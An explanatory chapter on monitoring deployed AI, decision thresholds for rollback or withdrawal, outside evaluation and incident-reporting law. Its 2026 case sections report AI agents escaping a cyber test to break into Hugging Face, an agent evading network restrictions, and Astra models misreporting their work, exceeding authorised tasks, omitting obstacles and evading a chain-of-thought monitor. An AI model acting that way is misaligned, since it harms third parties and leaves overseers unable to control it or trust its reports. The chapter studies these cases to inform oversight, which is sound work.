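Rao and colleagues report that some organisations may avoid monitoring because it costs money. One workshop participant said that developers have no incentive to build monitoring tools unless customers will pay for them. Others described pressure to move fast, even where mistakes have serious consequences, and difficulty hiring people who know what to monitor. A participant also complained that an organisation could take months to approve a field study internally, even one exempt from the usual rules for research on people.

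Participants also mentioned the *streetlight effect*, which means searching where data is easy to get instead of where the answer is likely to be. The tenants' ratings are an example.

An organisation that checks its AI system for problems may be worse off for doing so. If one developer checks 10,000 conversations and reports 12 dangerous answers, while its competitor checks none and reports none, the competitor appears safer. Disclosure can also reveal trade secrets or expose a company to lawsuits, and participants saw little incentive to report incidents. A council choosing between the two developers should therefore ask how many conversations each one checked before comparing what they found.

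### A rule for deciding when to act

Whoever notices a problem will rarely be certain that it is real. A simple rule is to act when:

probability that the problem is real × harm that acting would avoid > cost of acting

Suppose the council suspects that last week's update makes the service give bad advice about court hearings. Returning to the previous version would cost £5,000 in staff time and lost improvements. If the fault is real and the council does nothing, the fault will cause £100,000 of harm before somebody finds it another way. The harm is 20 times the cost, so the council should return to the previous version if the probability that the fault is real is above 5%.

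At a probability of 10%, it should therefore go back to the old version, even though doing so will be unnecessary nine times out of ten. Over ten such cases, it would spend £50,000 and expect to avoid £100,000 of harm.

This rule compares acting with doing nothing, but the council can also investigate first. Suppose an investigation takes a week, costs £500 and always gives the right answer. Any harm continues during that week. The table shows the expected total cost of each choice when the probability of a fault is 10%. The fault would do £100,000 of harm in either case, but would do it faster in the last column.

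| Choice | £10,000 of harm a week for ten weeks | £50,000 of harm a week for two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Roll back today | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Investigate for a week, then roll back if the fault is real | £2,000 | £6,000 |

The £2,000 is the £500 investigation plus a 10% chance of paying £10,000 for a week's harm and £5,000 for a rollback. When the harm is slow, investigating is the best choice if the probability is between about 0.6% and 30%. When the harm is fast, the range is only about 1.1% to 8.2%, so at 10% the council should roll back immediately.

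*Reversibility* matters because it affects how much a mistake costs. Rolling back is cheap here partly because the council can reinstall the update after a false alarm. Cancelling the developer's contract instead would cost £60,000, so the council would need to be 60% sure before doing it.

Some releases, such as publishing a model's weights, can't be undone, so the developer has to investigate beforehand. Evidence that would justify only closer monitoring of a model on the developer's own servers could therefore justify delaying the release of its weights.

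*Disputed values* also change the threshold. The £100,000 figure depends on how much weight the council gives to a lost home. If a tenants' group put the harm at £500,000 and the council's finance department put it at £20,000, their thresholds would be 1% and 25%. At a probability of 10%, they would disagree about what to do, and a slightly better estimate wouldn't help. But if an investigation showed that the probability was 40%, or 0.5%, they would agree on what to do without settling what a home is worth.

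The rule also explains why an operator may wait too long. Suppose the council would bear only £8,000 of the £100,000, mostly for emergency housing, and tenants would bear the rest. If it considered only its own budget, it would not act until it was 62.5% sure. A company that fears losing customers to a competitor may also wait too long, because it would bear the cost of acting while much of the harm would fall on other people.

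Nobody can reliably tell a probability of 4% from one of 6%, so the rule is of little use in close cases. It is most useful when the harm is so much larger than the cost that a rough guess is enough.

### Choosing a response

The council has more than one way to act, and the cheaper responses need less evidence.

| Response | Evidence that would justify it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | One credible lead, such as a complaint or an odd test result | Any harm continues in the meantime |
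| Restrict the system to some users or uses | Signs that the danger is concentrated in one group or one kind of request | With fewer users, rare harms take longer to appear |
| Roll back | Results that got worse after a change, even if nobody knows why | It won't fix a fault that the old version shares |
| Withdraw | Strong evidence that no available version is better than the best alternative | People lose whatever help the system gave them |

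OpenAI used several of these in 2026. In July, its AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role in the attack.

In August, OpenAI was preparing another model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. In OpenAI's internal safety policy, that level covers models that can find and exploit unknown security flaws without human help. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

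By September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company planned to release the model but limit its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. The restriction made sense because most customers don't need those features.

Rolling back worked for GPT-4o in 2025 because the previous version flattered users less. It would not have worked for Robodebt, which used income averaging from the start. Rolling back also doesn't help when the outside world has changed. If the council's service is wrong because benefit rules changed in April, the March version will be wrong too.

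### Writing the plan before launch

Participants in NIST's workshops said it was often unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". They asked who could act on a finding. Rao and colleagues report that participants also wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction.

The council could write a rule like this. Each week, advisers check 200 of the service's answers about court hearings. If four or more are dangerous, the duty manager stops the service from discussing hearings the same day and sends tenants who ask about them to an adviser. The service may discuss hearings again once advisers have checked 200 new test answers and found no more than one that is dangerous.

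The council can work out in advance how well this rule would perform. If 0.5% of answers are normally dangerous, the chance of finding four or more in a sample of 200 is about 2%, so the council should expect about one false alarm a year. If the rate rises to 3%, the rule has about an 85% chance of detecting it in the first week.

As with guardrails, the council should agree on the rule before launch, so nobody can explain away a bad result. A written rule also lets an outsider check whether the council followed it.

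The plan should name the person who decides, and it should not require the project's own manager to agree. Delays can happen even when the alarm works, and an agent can do a great deal in that time. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September 2026, when an OpenAI agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The company's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run.

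Different problems also need different people. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns across many outputs, and compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one AI-written report, a developer might notice that the model is getting worse and retrain it, and a compliance officer might order retraining after patients report problems. If the radiologist corrects each mistake without telling the developer, the developer may miss the pattern.

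A plan should also specify what would allow work to resume. OpenAI paused a large training run during the summer. In its account of the preparations for Astra, it says it restarted the run on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It was still holding back some smaller runs.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned to release in October. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

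Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at avoiding "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. An evaluator who counted only completed tasks would have judged the model better. The two changes may be connected, since a model that tries harder to get past obstacles may also try to get past the limits its user has set. Jain described the balance as difficult to find.

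Withholding the model was sensible by the rule above. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI could release the update later if its concerns proved unfounded, so OpenAI didn't need strong evidence of harm to justify waiting. It also had more evidence than before the GPT-4o launch, when its testers had only a vague sense that something was wrong.

But outsiders can't check the decision. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and that the original Wall Street Journal report did not name them. The press accounts don't give the scores or any threshold, so it is unclear whether OpenAI applied a limit it had set in advance or made a judgement after seeing the results. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause of the decline.

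On 17 November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

The new model has a weakness in one of the areas that worried OpenAI in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, has a section called "Blocker Deception". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This fault may be milder than the one in GPT-6.1, but the accounts of the September decision give no figures for comparison.

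OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was better than its predecessor at evading a monitor that reads its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores could therefore hide a decline. His interpretation is a good reason not to rely on the developer's tests alone.

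### What outside evaluators can add

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. By the 3/*n* rule described earlier, finding no such cases in 100 runs would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 3%.

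The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran different tests and got a less reassuring result. Mint reports that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. Both results can be correct, because a model may stay within limits in one situation and exceed them in another. But a customer who had read only OpenAI's announcement might have thought the problem was solved.

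Kim and colleagues point out that outside evaluators often lack access to important data, while internal ones have a conflict of interest. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. This suggests that access can matter as much as skill, though one failed team is weak evidence. Workshop participants also complained that outside evaluations are often one-off events, which would miss a fault introduced by the next update.

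Kim and colleagues distinguish an audit, which mainly examines a system's results after deployment, from assurance, which also examines how people built the system and made decisions about it. An audit of OpenAI's released products would reveal nothing about GPT-6.1 Astra, but an assurance team could ask whether OpenAI had written down its standard before the tests, who made the decision, and whether the company applied the same standard to GPT-6.2.

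To answer those questions, evaluators would probably need to work inside the company for months, where they would have better access and could see decisions as people make them. But they might come to share the staff's assumptions, and a company that can end their access at any time has power over what they report. Their contract should guarantee how long they can stay and let them publish their conclusions without the company's approval.

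### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems and imposes a duty to report serious incidents. Sidhu and colleagues explain that once this duty applies to a system, the reporting deadline under Article 73 depends on the harm.

| Incident | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
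| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

Breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights also count as serious incidents, but near misses don't.

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Unlike the European definition, California's includes some events that haven't yet hurt anyone. One example is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

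New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of a safety incident. An earlier version would have tied the term to much greater harm, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage.

OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to report the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, because it found them in its own tests before release. This may be reasonable, since a company that had to report every bad test result might run fewer tests. But it means the public learned about one of the year's most important safety decisions only because OpenAI chose to discuss it.

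These duties also work poorly for harm that is slow or spread across many people. The European Commission's draft reporting template has fields for when an incident started, ended and was detected. Sidhu and colleagues note that the end date is ambiguous even for ordinary incidents, because it could mean the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. If arrears among users of the tenants' service rise from 12% to 17% over a year, the council may not be able to give a start date either, and perhaps no single tenant's case will be serious enough to report.
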